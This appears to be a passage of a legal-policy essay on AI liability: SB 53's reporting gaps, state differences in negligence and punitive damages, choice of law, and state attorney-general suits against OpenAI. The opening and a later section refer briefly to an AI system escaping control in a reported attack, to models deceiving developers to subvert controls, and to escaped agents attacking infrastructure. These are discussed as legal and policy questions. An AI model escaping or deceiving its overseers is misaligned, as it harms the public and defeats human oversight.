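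California's SB 53 may not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack, the best-known loss of control of an AI system so far. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack is not known to have caused either. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A further category covers models that use deception to subvert the developer's controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test with the safeguards removed was designed to provoke an escape.

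SB 53 is also weak on remedies. It provides for fines of up to $1 million but does not expressly authorise a judge to order safer testing. A nuisance claim, by contrast, is meant to make someone end a danger. Because SB 53 mostly holds companies to plans that they write themselves, it is also hard to prove that a developer broke a vague one. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which would matter under SB 53 if those policies were part of the published plan.

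In this case the older laws cover more than SB 53 does, which is the best evidence so far that general law adds something even where an AI-specific statute exists. But the case is poor evidence that general law is enough, because California sued four months after the attack, does not yet have the facts it wants, and may not persuade its courts that risky software testing is a nuisance. The legislature could fix the definition in SB 53 with a short amendment.

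The EU's law may have a similar gap. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI can argue that this covers experimental models that never left the company, or were never meant to. The European Commission can reply that a developer's duty to manage serious risks lasts for a model's whole life, including its training, and that OpenAI sells closely related models in Europe. If the exemption applies, the Commission could inspect a chatbot sold in Europe but not a more dangerous experimental model inside OpenAI.

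### Other harms that fall through

Existing law does little about some harms even after they happen, including losses too small for anyone to sue over. Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers ten million people into overpaying by $4 each. They lose $40 million in total, but no one would hire a lawyer to recover $4, and many companies' terms bar customers from joining a class action. An attorney general can sue, so state enforcement works much better than tort law here, provided someone notices the pattern. But if the harm isn't financial, even an attorney general may have no claim. For example, when millions of people become slightly worse informed by relying on the same mistaken AI summaries, no company has necessarily deceived anyone or broken any law.

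Businesses that lose only money can also have trouble recovering it, even when the losses are large. In 2015 a natural gas well in Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, began a leak that lasted almost four months and led thousands of residents to leave their homes. Local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that they could not recover it in negligence, because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage. Judges worry that such claims would never end, since each business that loses customers buys less from others. If an escaped agent shut down a cloud provider for a day, shops that could not take orders would face the same rule. Unless a contract or some other law helped them, they would bear losses that might be far larger than the provider's.

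Victims of a hack may also be unable to show which model the hacker used. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). It let a woman with cancer sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she could not identify which of them had made the pills. Each company would pay according to its share of the market. That worked because the pills were all made to the same formula. AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their safeguards work, so dividing damages by market share would make careful developers pay for harm caused by other companies' less safe models.

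Plaintiffs may also be unable to recover damages from the developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey lost four fingers to a British company's metal-shearing machine. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the company, which had sold its machines through an American distributor without targeting that state. A Chinese developer that posts a model online for anyone to download could make a similar argument. Even if that argument failed, the plaintiff would have to collect from a company whose assets might all be in China. The American business that built a product on the model is easier to sue, but it may be small and may have had no way to find the flaw.

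AI-specific statutes do not automatically close these gaps. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only catastrophes, so neither would help the shops or the overcharged customers. A state also has as much trouble collecting a fine from a company abroad as a plaintiff has collecting damages. A regulator that controls access to a market has more leverage because it can keep out a product whose maker refuses to answer questions, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

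## How much does liability change from one state to another?

Even when existing law clearly covers an injury, the victim may collect millions of dollars in one state and nothing in another. Judges and legislators in each state have developed tort law separately, and they disagree about basic questions, such as what should happen when the victim was careless too.

### One $5 million claim in three states

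Suppose an adult asks a chatbot whether it is safe to combine two medicines, follows its bad advice and suffers permanent kidney damage. A jury finds the developer negligent and values the injury at $5 million. It also finds the user partly at fault because both packets warned against the combination.

| User's share of the fault | Virginia | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
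| 60% | $0 | $0 | $2 million |

In Virginia, a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to the injury generally recovers nothing in a negligence suit. This rule, called contributory negligence, was once standard across the country. It also applies in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and, for most cases, the District of Columbia. California's Supreme Court abandoned it in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), and the state's courts now reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, however large. Florida did the same until March 2023, when its legislature barred plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault from recovering anything. Most states have a similar cutoff, and Louisiana adopted one in January 2026.

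Under Florida's rule, a user who is 50% at fault collects $2.5 million, but one who is 51% at fault collects nothing. Jurors have no formula for choosing the percentage, so a developer's lawyers would spend much of a Florida trial blaming the user. The cutoff also applies to product liability claims, so the user cannot avoid it by suing over a defect.

OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would be stronger in Virginia than in California. If a Virginia jury found that a user's misuse was careless and contributed to the injury, a negligence claim would normally fail completely. The main exception is when the plaintiff proves that the company acted with wilful or wanton disregard for safety, because the victim's ordinary carelessness is then no defence. Internal documents about known dangers would therefore matter even more in Virginia.

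But Virginia isn't always the best state for a developer. Suppose the user did nothing wrong, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on a telehealth company that built its service on the model and has since gone bankrupt. In Virginia, the user can collect the full $5 million from the developer. In Florida, the developer owes only its share, $1.5 million. California makes each defendant liable for all the financial losses but only its share of the rest. If $3 million of the $5 million is for medical bills and lost earnings, the developer owes $3.6 million. A company looking for the strictest state would have to know in advance who else would be at fault and whether they could pay.

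### Defects, caps and deadlines

| | Virginia | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on punitive damages | $350,000 | Usually three times compensation, or $500,000 if that is more | None in statute |
| Usual deadline for a negligence suit | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| General ban on unfair practices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Standard consumer-protection penalty, per violation | Up to $2,500 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $2,500 |

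Courts in Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise strict product liability in tort. Injured people in these five states can sue for negligence or for breach of the implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use. In Massachusetts, warranty law gives plaintiffs almost everything that strict liability would. But warranty law applies mainly to the sale of goods, so a developer can still argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a good.

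None of the three states in the table caps ordinary compensation in a case like this, but some others do. Idaho limits each plaintiff to roughly $500,000 for grief, pain and other non-financial losses, unless the defendant was at least reckless. This cap would affect the parents of a dead teenager more than most plaintiffs. Parents rarely depend on their child's earnings, so nearly all of what a jury might award them is for grief and lost companionship.

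The differences are largest for punitive damages. If the jury in the medicine case awarded the full $5 million and also found the conduct bad enough to punish, it could add at most $350,000 in Virginia and normally at most $15 million in Florida. Nebraska's courts read the state constitution as forbidding punitive damages. Weil's plan to charge companies for near misses through punitive damages would therefore collect nothing in Nebraska and almost nothing in Virginia, unless those states changed their law.

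Filing deadlines matter because a family may not find the chat logs until long after the injury. Tennessee generally allows one year for a personal injury suit, while Maine allows six. Many states count the time only from when a reasonable person would have discovered the cause, and most pause the count for an injured child. But the pause often does not cover the parents' own claim over a death. Parents who find the chat logs after fourteen months could therefore be too late in one state and have years left in another.

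### What each attorney general can add

Virginia's consumer statute bans deception and a list of specific practices, but it has no general ban on unfair practices. The state's attorney general could challenge a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. Challenging the chatbot's design would be much harder, because that usually requires arguing that the design is unfair.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 made the same core allegations and added claims based on local law. Bloomberg Government had described Kentucky's earlier complaint against Character Technologies as a template that other states could adapt in this way, using their own consumer and privacy statutes.

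Arkansas filed a complaint in Faulkner County against eight OpenAI companies. The state wants $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted one violation for each of 200,000 users, and 20,000 of them were older or disabled, the maximum would be $2.2 billion.

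Arkansas also accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper age checks and keeping it too long. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the state objects to using young people's data for targeted advertising. The Arkansas privacy statute protects teenagers up to 16, while the federal children's privacy law stops at 12. But the state law took effect only in July 2026, so the claim can cover little more than three months of conduct before the suit.

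Montana has an easier route than Arizona to challenge much the same ChatGPT design. Arizona must show that the chatbot's humanlike manner was part of a deceptive or unfair practice. Montana's privacy law limits features that prolong a minor's time online, so the state can focus on whether the feature kept minors online longer and whether OpenAI had consent, without proving that anyone was misled or hurt. Montana also alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and users' precise locations without consent.

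Iowa has the highest basic penalty of the three, at up to $40,000 per violation. It can ask for up to $5,000 more when the victim is older, and it says that OpenAI courted older residents with events such as AI-skills sessions. But Iowa's legislature, unusually, has partly settled how to count violations. Repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create more violations. An advertising campaign that reached 200,000 users could therefore cost a company $2 billion in Florida and $40,000 in Iowa. Iowa can still argue that different false statements are separate violations. It can also seek refunds and an injunction, which are probably worth more to it than the penalty.

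### Which state's law applies?

An attorney general doesn't have to work out which state's law applies, because the office enforces its own state's statutes, usually in its own state's courts. A private lawsuit can involve a user in one state and a developer in another, and the judge then has to choose between the two states' laws.

States use different methods to choose which state's law applies. Virginia's courts apply the law of the place where the injury happened. Florida's courts, like those in many other states, apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, considering where the injury and the careless conduct occurred and where the parties are based. That is usually the state where the injury happened. A federal judge hearing a state-law claim uses the method of the state where the court sits.

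California's method has three steps. The judge first asks whether the two states' laws differ, then whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law to the facts. If both do, the judge applies the law of the state whose policy would be harmed more if the other state's law applied.

If the user who combined the medicines lives in Virginia and was 20% at fault, a Virginia court would apply Virginia law and award nothing. But the user can sue OpenAI in San Francisco, where it has its headquarters, and argue that California law applies.

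The user's best precedent is probably *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). A man from Mexico died in a car crash in California, and Mexican law limited the damages to less than $2,000. California's Supreme Court refused to apply the limit, reasoning that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian drivers from paying damages. By the same reasoning, Virginia has no interest in protecting a Californian company from paying damages to a Virginian.

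In response, OpenAI would cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). In that case, a man had been exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma, whose law barred his claim because too much time had passed since the equipment was installed. The same California court applied Oklahoma's law, even though the manufacturer was not based there, because a state may want to limit the liability of any company that does business within its borders. Virginia could likewise want to limit the liability of companies that serve Virginians. But the manufacturer in *McCann* was not based in California, and California has a stronger reason to discourage carelessness at OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. Neither precedent clearly settles which state's law would apply, and the difference to the user is $4 million.

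OpenAI's consumer terms are governed by California law, which might help the user. But a user who relies on that clause may also have to accept the contract's arbitration clause.

Suing in the developer's home state also helps a plaintiff stay in state court, because federal law generally does not let a company move such a case to federal court merely because the parties come from different states. A family that sues OpenAI in a California state court can therefore usually keep a state judge and jury.

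### Florida gets its case back

When Florida sued OpenAI in state court, the company moved the case to federal court. It argued that the case raised a question of federal law because Florida accused it of violating the federal children's privacy law. OpenAI could not move the case on the ground that the parties came from different states, because a state is not legally a citizen of any state.

The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On July 10 Florida asked her to send it back to state court, arguing that the federal violations were only one of several ways to prove its state consumer-protection claims. Florida also asked for its legal costs, arguing that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for moving the case to federal court.

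The federal court sent the case back to state court in September. Mealey's reported that it did so because it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, and because complete preemption did not apply. Complete preemption is a rare doctrine under which federal law replaces a state claim so thoroughly that courts treat the claim as federal from the start. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that the ruling sent back the claims against both Altman and OpenAI.

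The decision concerned only which court should hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that federal law blocks some of Florida's claims, because ordinary preemption is a defence that state judges can consider. Defendants generally cannot appeal a decision that returns a case to state court for lack of jurisdiction.

Florida sued Meta in a Florida federal court in 2023 over alleged violations of child privacy law, on the same day that a coalition of states sued in California. In November 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of Oakland refused to send most of the case back to Florida, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024). In its case against OpenAI, Florida left out the federal claim and kept the case in Florida.

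The October states sued in their own courts too. Congress lets companies move some large group lawsuits to federal court, but the Supreme Court held in *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014) that a state suing on its residents' behalf does not count as a group of plaintiffs. Counting Florida and California, ten state judges could soon be deciding similar questions about OpenAI, and none has to follow another's rulings.

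### Putting similar cases before one judge

Private suits are easier to combine. Through multidistrict litigation, a panel of federal judges can send related cases pending in several federal courts to one judge for the stages before trial. The companies hand over their documents once, and each witness usually testifies once. But the judge must apply the law that each original court would have applied, so Virginia's rules still govern a Virginian's claim. Cases that do not settle must return to their original courts for trial, unless the parties agree otherwise.

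Multidistrict litigation cannot include cases in state court. California's coordination of *Raine* and the other ChatGPT suits prevents the state's judges from ruling differently in those suits on questions such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but it does not bind judges in other states.

Two coordinated groups of social media cases diverged on whether much the same apps could be products, even though both judges sat in California. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was managing the cases in California's state courts, rejected the product liability claims but let the families sue for negligence. A month later Gonzalez Rogers, who was managing the federal cases, examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product liability claims continue.

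Lawyers and judges often choose a few representative cases, called bellwethers, to try first. The verdicts do not decide the remaining cases, but they help the parties estimate what those cases are worth. The verdict for K.G.M., the woman who sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, served that purpose. Because the Breathitt County case settled, school districts had no similar verdict to guide them.

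A bellwether trial is less useful for predicting other cases when the law differs. If a California jury awards $2 million to a ChatGPT user who was 60% at fault, OpenAI will learn something about how jurors react to its documents, but it still won't owe anything in negligence to a Florida user who was equally at fault.

A multistate settlement reduces the differences between states more than any of these procedures. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, counted 33 states that brought the federal suit against Meta and 51 attorneys general in the final agreement. Virginia gets the same two-hour limit for teenagers as California, even though Virginia's attorney general could not have relied on a general ban on unfair practices.

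The agreement also removed a conflict between legal duties. Meta has to find children under 13, but collecting the data needed to identify them could itself violate children's privacy laws. According to ComplexDiscovery, the attorneys general gave up specified claims over this data under the federal children's privacy law and similar state laws. In general, Meta may keep the age-check data only long enough to determine whether a user is a child. A chatbot company that settled with the states would need similar protection, since Arkansas criticises OpenAI both for checking ages badly and for keeping children's data too long.

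No settlement can force a state to join. Texas negotiated its own agreement with Meta for more than $1 billion, as JURIST reported, which is a little over $30 per resident and close to what California will receive. In New Mexico, a court order limits minors to 90 hours a month. Applying the settlement's two-hour daily limit there would keep minors to at most 62 hours a month, unless their parents lifted it, as the settlement allows. Because those teenagers could exceed 90 hours, Meta would need some extra engineering to combine the two rules.

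### What the Constitution prevents

The Constitution lets states adopt different tort laws, but it restricts where plaintiffs can sue, how far a state can regulate business outside its borders and how much a jury can award in punitive damages.

*Where plaintiffs can sue.* A court needs power over the defendant, called personal jurisdiction. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), Ford argued that Montana's courts could not hear a case about a woman's death in a Ford Explorer crash there, because it had built the car in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington state. The Supreme Court disagreed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana.

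OpenAI would struggle in any state to argue, as Ford did, that the courts there cannot hear a suit by a resident injured there. Florida's complaint says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, according to PPC Land. But plaintiffs cannot sue in any state they like. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court stopped hundreds of people from suing a drug company in California because they did not live there, had not taken the drug there and had not been injured there. A Virginian can sue OpenAI at home or in California, but usually not in a third state with more generous juries. Pennsylvania is a possible exception, because it requires out-of-state companies to accept lawsuits there when they register to do business, and the Supreme Court upheld this rule in 2023.

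Courts have long inferred from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce that states may not burden that commerce too heavily. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions. Almost all of California's pork comes from other states, so the law effectively regulated how farmers elsewhere keep their animals. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected a general rule against state laws that have large effects elsewhere, although most justices agreed that a burden clearly greater than the local benefits could still be unconstitutional.

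After *Ross*, a state can probably require a chatbot to be safe for its own residents even if the developer finds it cheaper to change the product everywhere. Arkansas goes further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. It is also one of the states seeking limits on self-improving models. The California law in *Ross* applied only to pork sold in California, but OpenAI may never offer some of these models to anyone in Arkansas. Arkansas can answer that an escaped agent could attack a hospital in Little Rock from anywhere. That is a serious argument, but accepting it would let any state stop the same research, which makes the burden on commerce hard to justify.

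*How heavily a jury can punish.* In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by about 1,000 similar sales nationwide. Alabama's Supreme Court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court still found it grossly excessive and held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales in other states that were lawful there. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) added that a state generally has no legitimate interest in punishing acts committed elsewhere, even unlawful ones.

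These decisions narrow the gap between states somewhat. California has no statutory cap on punitive damages, but if a plaintiff won $5 million in compensation, courts would rarely uphold a punitive award above $45 million, nine times as much, and a judge might allow no more than $5 million because the compensation is already large. An Arkansas jury can punish OpenAI for what it did to Arkansans, but not for what it did to users in other states.

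### Does the patchwork hurt small developers?

Two common claims about state AI laws are less convincing when applied to tort law. One is that small developers cannot afford to follow fifty sets of rules. The other, the usual reply, is that companies follow the strictest state and ignore the rest. Both claims are mainly about statutes, which tell a company what to build, report or disclose.

The best-known cost figures are forecasts about privacy statutes. In 2019, economists working for California's Department of Justice estimated that complying with the state's first consumer privacy law would initially cost $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee for a business with 10 people, but $2,000 per employee for one with 1,000. Because the estimate covers a single law, it measures the cost of regulation rather than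 the added cost of complying with laws that differ between states.

In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants one federal privacy law, estimated that fifty different state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses paying at least $200 billion of it. The estimate assumed that every state would pass its own law, but fewer than half had done so four years later. It was also a projection rather than a measure of what businesses had spent. No comparable estimate exists for differences in AI liability.

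Small companies sometimes stop serving a state. In August 2025 Bluesky, a social network with a few dozen employees, blocked users in Mississippi, saying it could not afford to build the age checks that a new state law required. A larger rival could have paid for them. Legislatures can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California did when it excluded them from the main duties in its frontier AI law.

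Tort law has no exemption for small developers, so it could be harder on them than statutes are. But it does not require a company to build a different product for each state. Improving a chatbot's advice about medicines reduces the company's liability in Virginia, Florida and California. The extra costs of differing state rules are mostly legal research, insurance that is harder to price and uncertainty about what a claim will cost. Most of the expense of a lawsuit would remain if every state had the same rules. It might even increase if they all adopted California's treatment of careless users, because a developer would then pay much more.

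The advice to follow the strictest state also makes little sense here, because a developer cannot comply with a rule about how to divide a loss. A company with one national product will instead consider its average liability across states. If the medicine case happened once in each of the three states, with the user 20% at fault each time, the developer would pay $8 million for $15 million of harm. If the user were 60% at fault, it would pay $2 million. Some of that reduction is deliberate, because the user should have been more careful too. But Virginia's rule removes the company's negligence liability entirely even when the user was only slightly careless, and a product designed for the national average will be less safe as a result.

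Some judges have noticed that a single national price also gives them a reason to favour plaintiffs. In *Blankenship v. General Motors* (1991), West Virginia's Supreme Court pointed out that its residents already paid for other states' verdicts through the national price of a car. A small state that was tougher on plaintiffs would deprive its residents of compensation without making cars cheaper, so the court called generous rules "simple self-defense". The same logic applies to a chatbot subscription that costs the same in every state.

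Legislatures often make lawsuits harder to win, because they worry about insurance prices and want to attract businesses. Florida did this for negligence suits in 2023. In 2026 its attorney general included negligence in the state's case against OpenAI, but a Florida family whose child was found 51% at fault would collect nothing in a negligence suit of its own.

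## Should prosecutors, juries and private lawyers set AI policy?

Critics use the phrase "regulation by litigation" for lawsuits that produce rules no legislature has passed. Texas's suit against OpenAI is a good example. On October 23, 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton asked a court in Collin County to stop the company from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has "reviewed its safety guardrails and approved its release", according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The AI law that the Texas legislature adopted the year before does not require anyone to approve a new model before its release. Paxton also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. He relies on a 2023 law about children's safety online and on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer law from 1973. If the judge grants the whole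 request, Texas will have a licensing system for one company's AI models that its legislature has not voted on.

### Rules that nobody voted on

Critics made the same complaint about earlier lawsuits against the tobacco industry. In *Smoke-Filled Rooms* (2002), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the tobacco settlement was really a tax on smokers, which state officials and cigarette companies had negotiated in private. He thought elected legislatures should decide such taxes. Viscusi had been an expert witness for the tobacco companies, but some people on the left shared his objection. In 2000, Robert Reich, President Clinton's first labor secretary, called the government's lawsuit against tobacco companies and its threatened suit against gun makers "faux legislation".

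R Street applies the argument to AI and quotes the Yale legal scholar George Priest, who thinks civil courts "have become the most powerful regulatory institution of the modern state". R Street wants courts to enforce the voluntary standards it prefers instead of inventing their own. It also suggests supervised trials of new products and a quick, cheap way to settle common disputes. But it would keep general consumer-protection law, so in a case like Paxton's it would probably object more to what he wants the judge to order than to the law he cites.

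A federal agency that writes a rule generally has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones, but the parties to a lawsuit don't. A judge must approve a consent judgment, but that is a limited check. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the Meta settlement on the day she received it, so nobody outside the case had time to object. She knew the case well by then, but she did not have to decide whether two hours a day is the right limit for a sixteen-year-old.

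This problem has a fairly simple remedy. Since 1974, Congress has required the Justice Department to publish its proposed antitrust settlements and take comments for 60 days before a judge approves them. State legislatures could require the same for settlements that change how an AI product works. Moving the subject to a federal agency would not guarantee open rulemaking. The FTC has made much of its privacy policy by settling with one company at a time, though it usually invites comments on those settlements.

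Juries are limited in a different way, because each sees only one case. Jurors in *Raine* would hear about Adam for weeks. If ChatGPT has talked other teenagers out of suicide, the jurors would learn about them only from experts and statistics. A regulator could study millions of conversations before deciding when a chatbot should end one. But a jury decides only what one family should receive. It doesn't write a rule, so the company then decides what to change. Agencies can also give too much weight to visible victims. Drug regulators, for example, get far more blame for approving a dangerous medicine than for delaying a good one.

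Delay is a serious objection to relying on lawsuits, because it can change who wins. Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, cites the copyright suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the court file had more than 1,300 entries, and the trial court still seemed far from a decision. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue had doubled in three months to nearly $20 billion. As companies invest more money on the assumption that they may train models on copyrighted text, it becomes harder for a judge to rule against them.

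His argument applies less to a suit that asks for age checks, because these would not threaten the industry even if they came late. It applies fully to Texas's request for control over new models. Wilf-Townsend recommends more rulemaking by agencies, clear conditions under which companies are not liable, reliance on independent auditors and faster court procedure. But agencies are often slow too, since a major federal rule can take years to write and companies can then challenge it in court.

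Legislatures sometimes overrule results they dislike. Cities began suing gun makers in 1998, partly to change how the companies designed and sold guns, and Congress barred most such suits in 2005. A settlement is harder to overrule because the company has already promised a court that it will comply.

### Injured people, bounty hunters and attorneys general

Some critics of regulation by litigation do not want fewer government lawsuits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a white paper for the centrist Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) accept that existing law already covers deceptive uses of AI and that injured people should be able to sue. They object to new AI statutes that would let private lawyers sue over violations that hurt nobody and collect the penalties. The paper's press release, *New PPI Report Warns* (2025), calls this "bounty hunting"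 and says attorneys general should enforce AI laws instead.

One of their examples is the Illinois law on biometric data. It lets people sue a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without written consent. They can recover $1,000 for each careless violation and $5,000 for each reckless one, even if they suffered no other harm. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints to log in to a computer system, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature amended the law the next year so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans.

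That is good evidence against statutory penalties that require no injury. It is little evidence against *Raine*, because a family suing over a death is the kind of plaintiff Goldberg and Hansen want to protect. California's chatbot law also mostly avoids the problem, because only a person injured by a violation can claim the $1,000 it provides.

Kevin Frazier, the Texas legal scholar who thinks tort law is premature for AI, is much more comfortable with enforcement by attorneys general. In *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* (2025), he points out that consumer-protection statutes already apply to any technology, while a new AI law may take a year or more to come into effect. An attorney general can also publish guidance, which tells developers how the law applies to them without stopping their research. Frazier wants legislators to give these offices money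 and technical help instead of writing detailed AI rules that soon go out of date.

Frazier's main example is Paxton's settlement with Pieces Technologies over one advertised error rate. Frazier wrote in March 2025, before any state had asked a judge to stop a company from releasing new models. His argument for enforcement by attorneys general is convincing for suits like the one against Pieces, but in the OpenAI suit, Paxton is asking a court to do what Frazier did not want legislatures to do.

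### Political investigations

Consumer-protection laws are worded broadly enough that an attorney general can use them to investigate a chatbot's answers about politics as well as to sue over a false promise of safety. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative media group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and three put Donald Trump last. In his office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, he called such answers "propaganda masquerading as fact" and said they might violate the state's consumer-protection law.

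In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) asked for every document about the reasoning, training data or design that had led its chatbot, Copilot, to rank Trump unfavourably. He wrote that Copilot was one of three chatbots that had put Trump last, but in the press release he named the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. He therefore made at least one factual error in an inquiry about factual accuracy.

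A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so Missouri would have found it very hard to prove that the ranking deceived anyone. Bailey's threat was also constitutionally doubtful. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing other people's speech. Two legal scholars quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* said the AI companies would have a strong legal case if they resisted. But one of them, Evelyn Douek of Stanford, added that officials often aren't trying to win in court. An official can shame a company with its own embarrassing emails, and the company may prefer to appease him. Bailey had asked for "voluntary compliance", so there was no order for a judge to review.

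Paxton went further with a legally binding demand. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that Elon Musk's social network X was placing companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Four days later, X sued the group and Paxton opened an investigation of it under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the law he has since used against OpenAI. He demanded records of the group's funding and of its communications about Musk's purchase of X, although the group had no significant ties to Texas. A judge blocked the demand in April 2024, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that order in May 2025. The appeals court noted in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025) that Paxton did not dispute that the investigation was retaliatory. The judge found that the investigation had already led Media Matters to censor itself, according to MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's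 Probe Of Media Matters*.

In June 2026 another federal judge ordered Paxton to drop a deceptive-practices suit against ActBlue, which processes donations to Democrats (Fox 26 Houston, *Federal judge blocks Paxton's lawsuit against Democratic fundraising platform*, 2026).

Republicans are not the only ones who do this. New Jersey's attorney general, appointed by a Democratic governor, subpoenaed the names of donors to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres. On April 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026). The Court reasoned that the subpoena alone injured the group because it would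 discourage people from donating. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* explains that this finding was about whether the group had a right to sue.

*First Choice* would help an AI company only in certain investigations. A company that received a subpoena about its chatbot's opinion of a president could argue that the demand itself burdens its speech. That argument would be much harder to make about a subpoena for safety test results, so the ruling probably does not threaten the 42-state investigation of OpenAI.

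Paxton's suit against OpenAI is harder to judge because it combines serious allegations with an obvious political interest. When he filed it, he was running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT. Grok has let users make pornographic deepfakes from photographs, including photographs of children. California is investigating, but Texas has taken no action against Musk, according to *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026). The claims against OpenAI may still be true, and attorneys general with no such tie to Musk have made similar ones. But a judge has reason to ask why the order should cover OpenAI's models and not Grok.

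Elections work poorly as a check on attorneys general who abuse their office in AI cases, although they are the usual answer to that concern. Suing an unpopular technology company may win votes, and people in other states cannot vote against an attorney general whose lawsuit changes the product they use.

A coalition of state attorneys general is a better safeguard against partisan investigations. In *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, Stan (2026) describes an investigation of user safety, data practices and child protection. Neither party holds 42 attorney general's offices, so an investigation that size needs support from both.

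A federal agency would not remove the political risk. In May 2025, two months after President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, the agency sent Media Matters its own demand. It asked for the group's budgets and for the data and code behind its studies of online advertising, according to a D.C. Circuit (2025) order. A judge blocked that demand too and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC appealed. With fifty attorneys general, a company faces more officials who might target it, but a politicised federal agency has authority over the whole country and no counterpart of equal power run by the other party.

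### Who does the work?

To win a case about how OpenAI designed a language model, an attorney general needs people who understand the technology. Frazier says that many offices lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI and that their consumer complaint systems are hard to understand. A parent confused by such a system may never report a chatbot conversation that would have started a case.

Even a large attorney general's office can have few people working on antitrust and consumer protection. The Texas office has about 4,000 employees, but many of them collect child support, according to The Texas Tribune's *After whistleblowers left Texas attorney general's office* (2021). It has more than 700 lawyers, and a little over 80 people worked in its antitrust and consumer-protection divisions in the early 2020s. The FTC might not do better, since it has fewer than 1,500 employees to cover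 most of the national economy. Attorneys general can also pool their staff, as they did when one office led the investigation of OpenAI for the others.

Texas has hired private law firms because, Attorney General Ken Paxton says, his office cannot match the resources of the largest companies by itself. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune published in 2025, the office has signed 13 contingency-fee contracts since 2015, which pay a firm only if the state wins or settles. California and New York had signed none.

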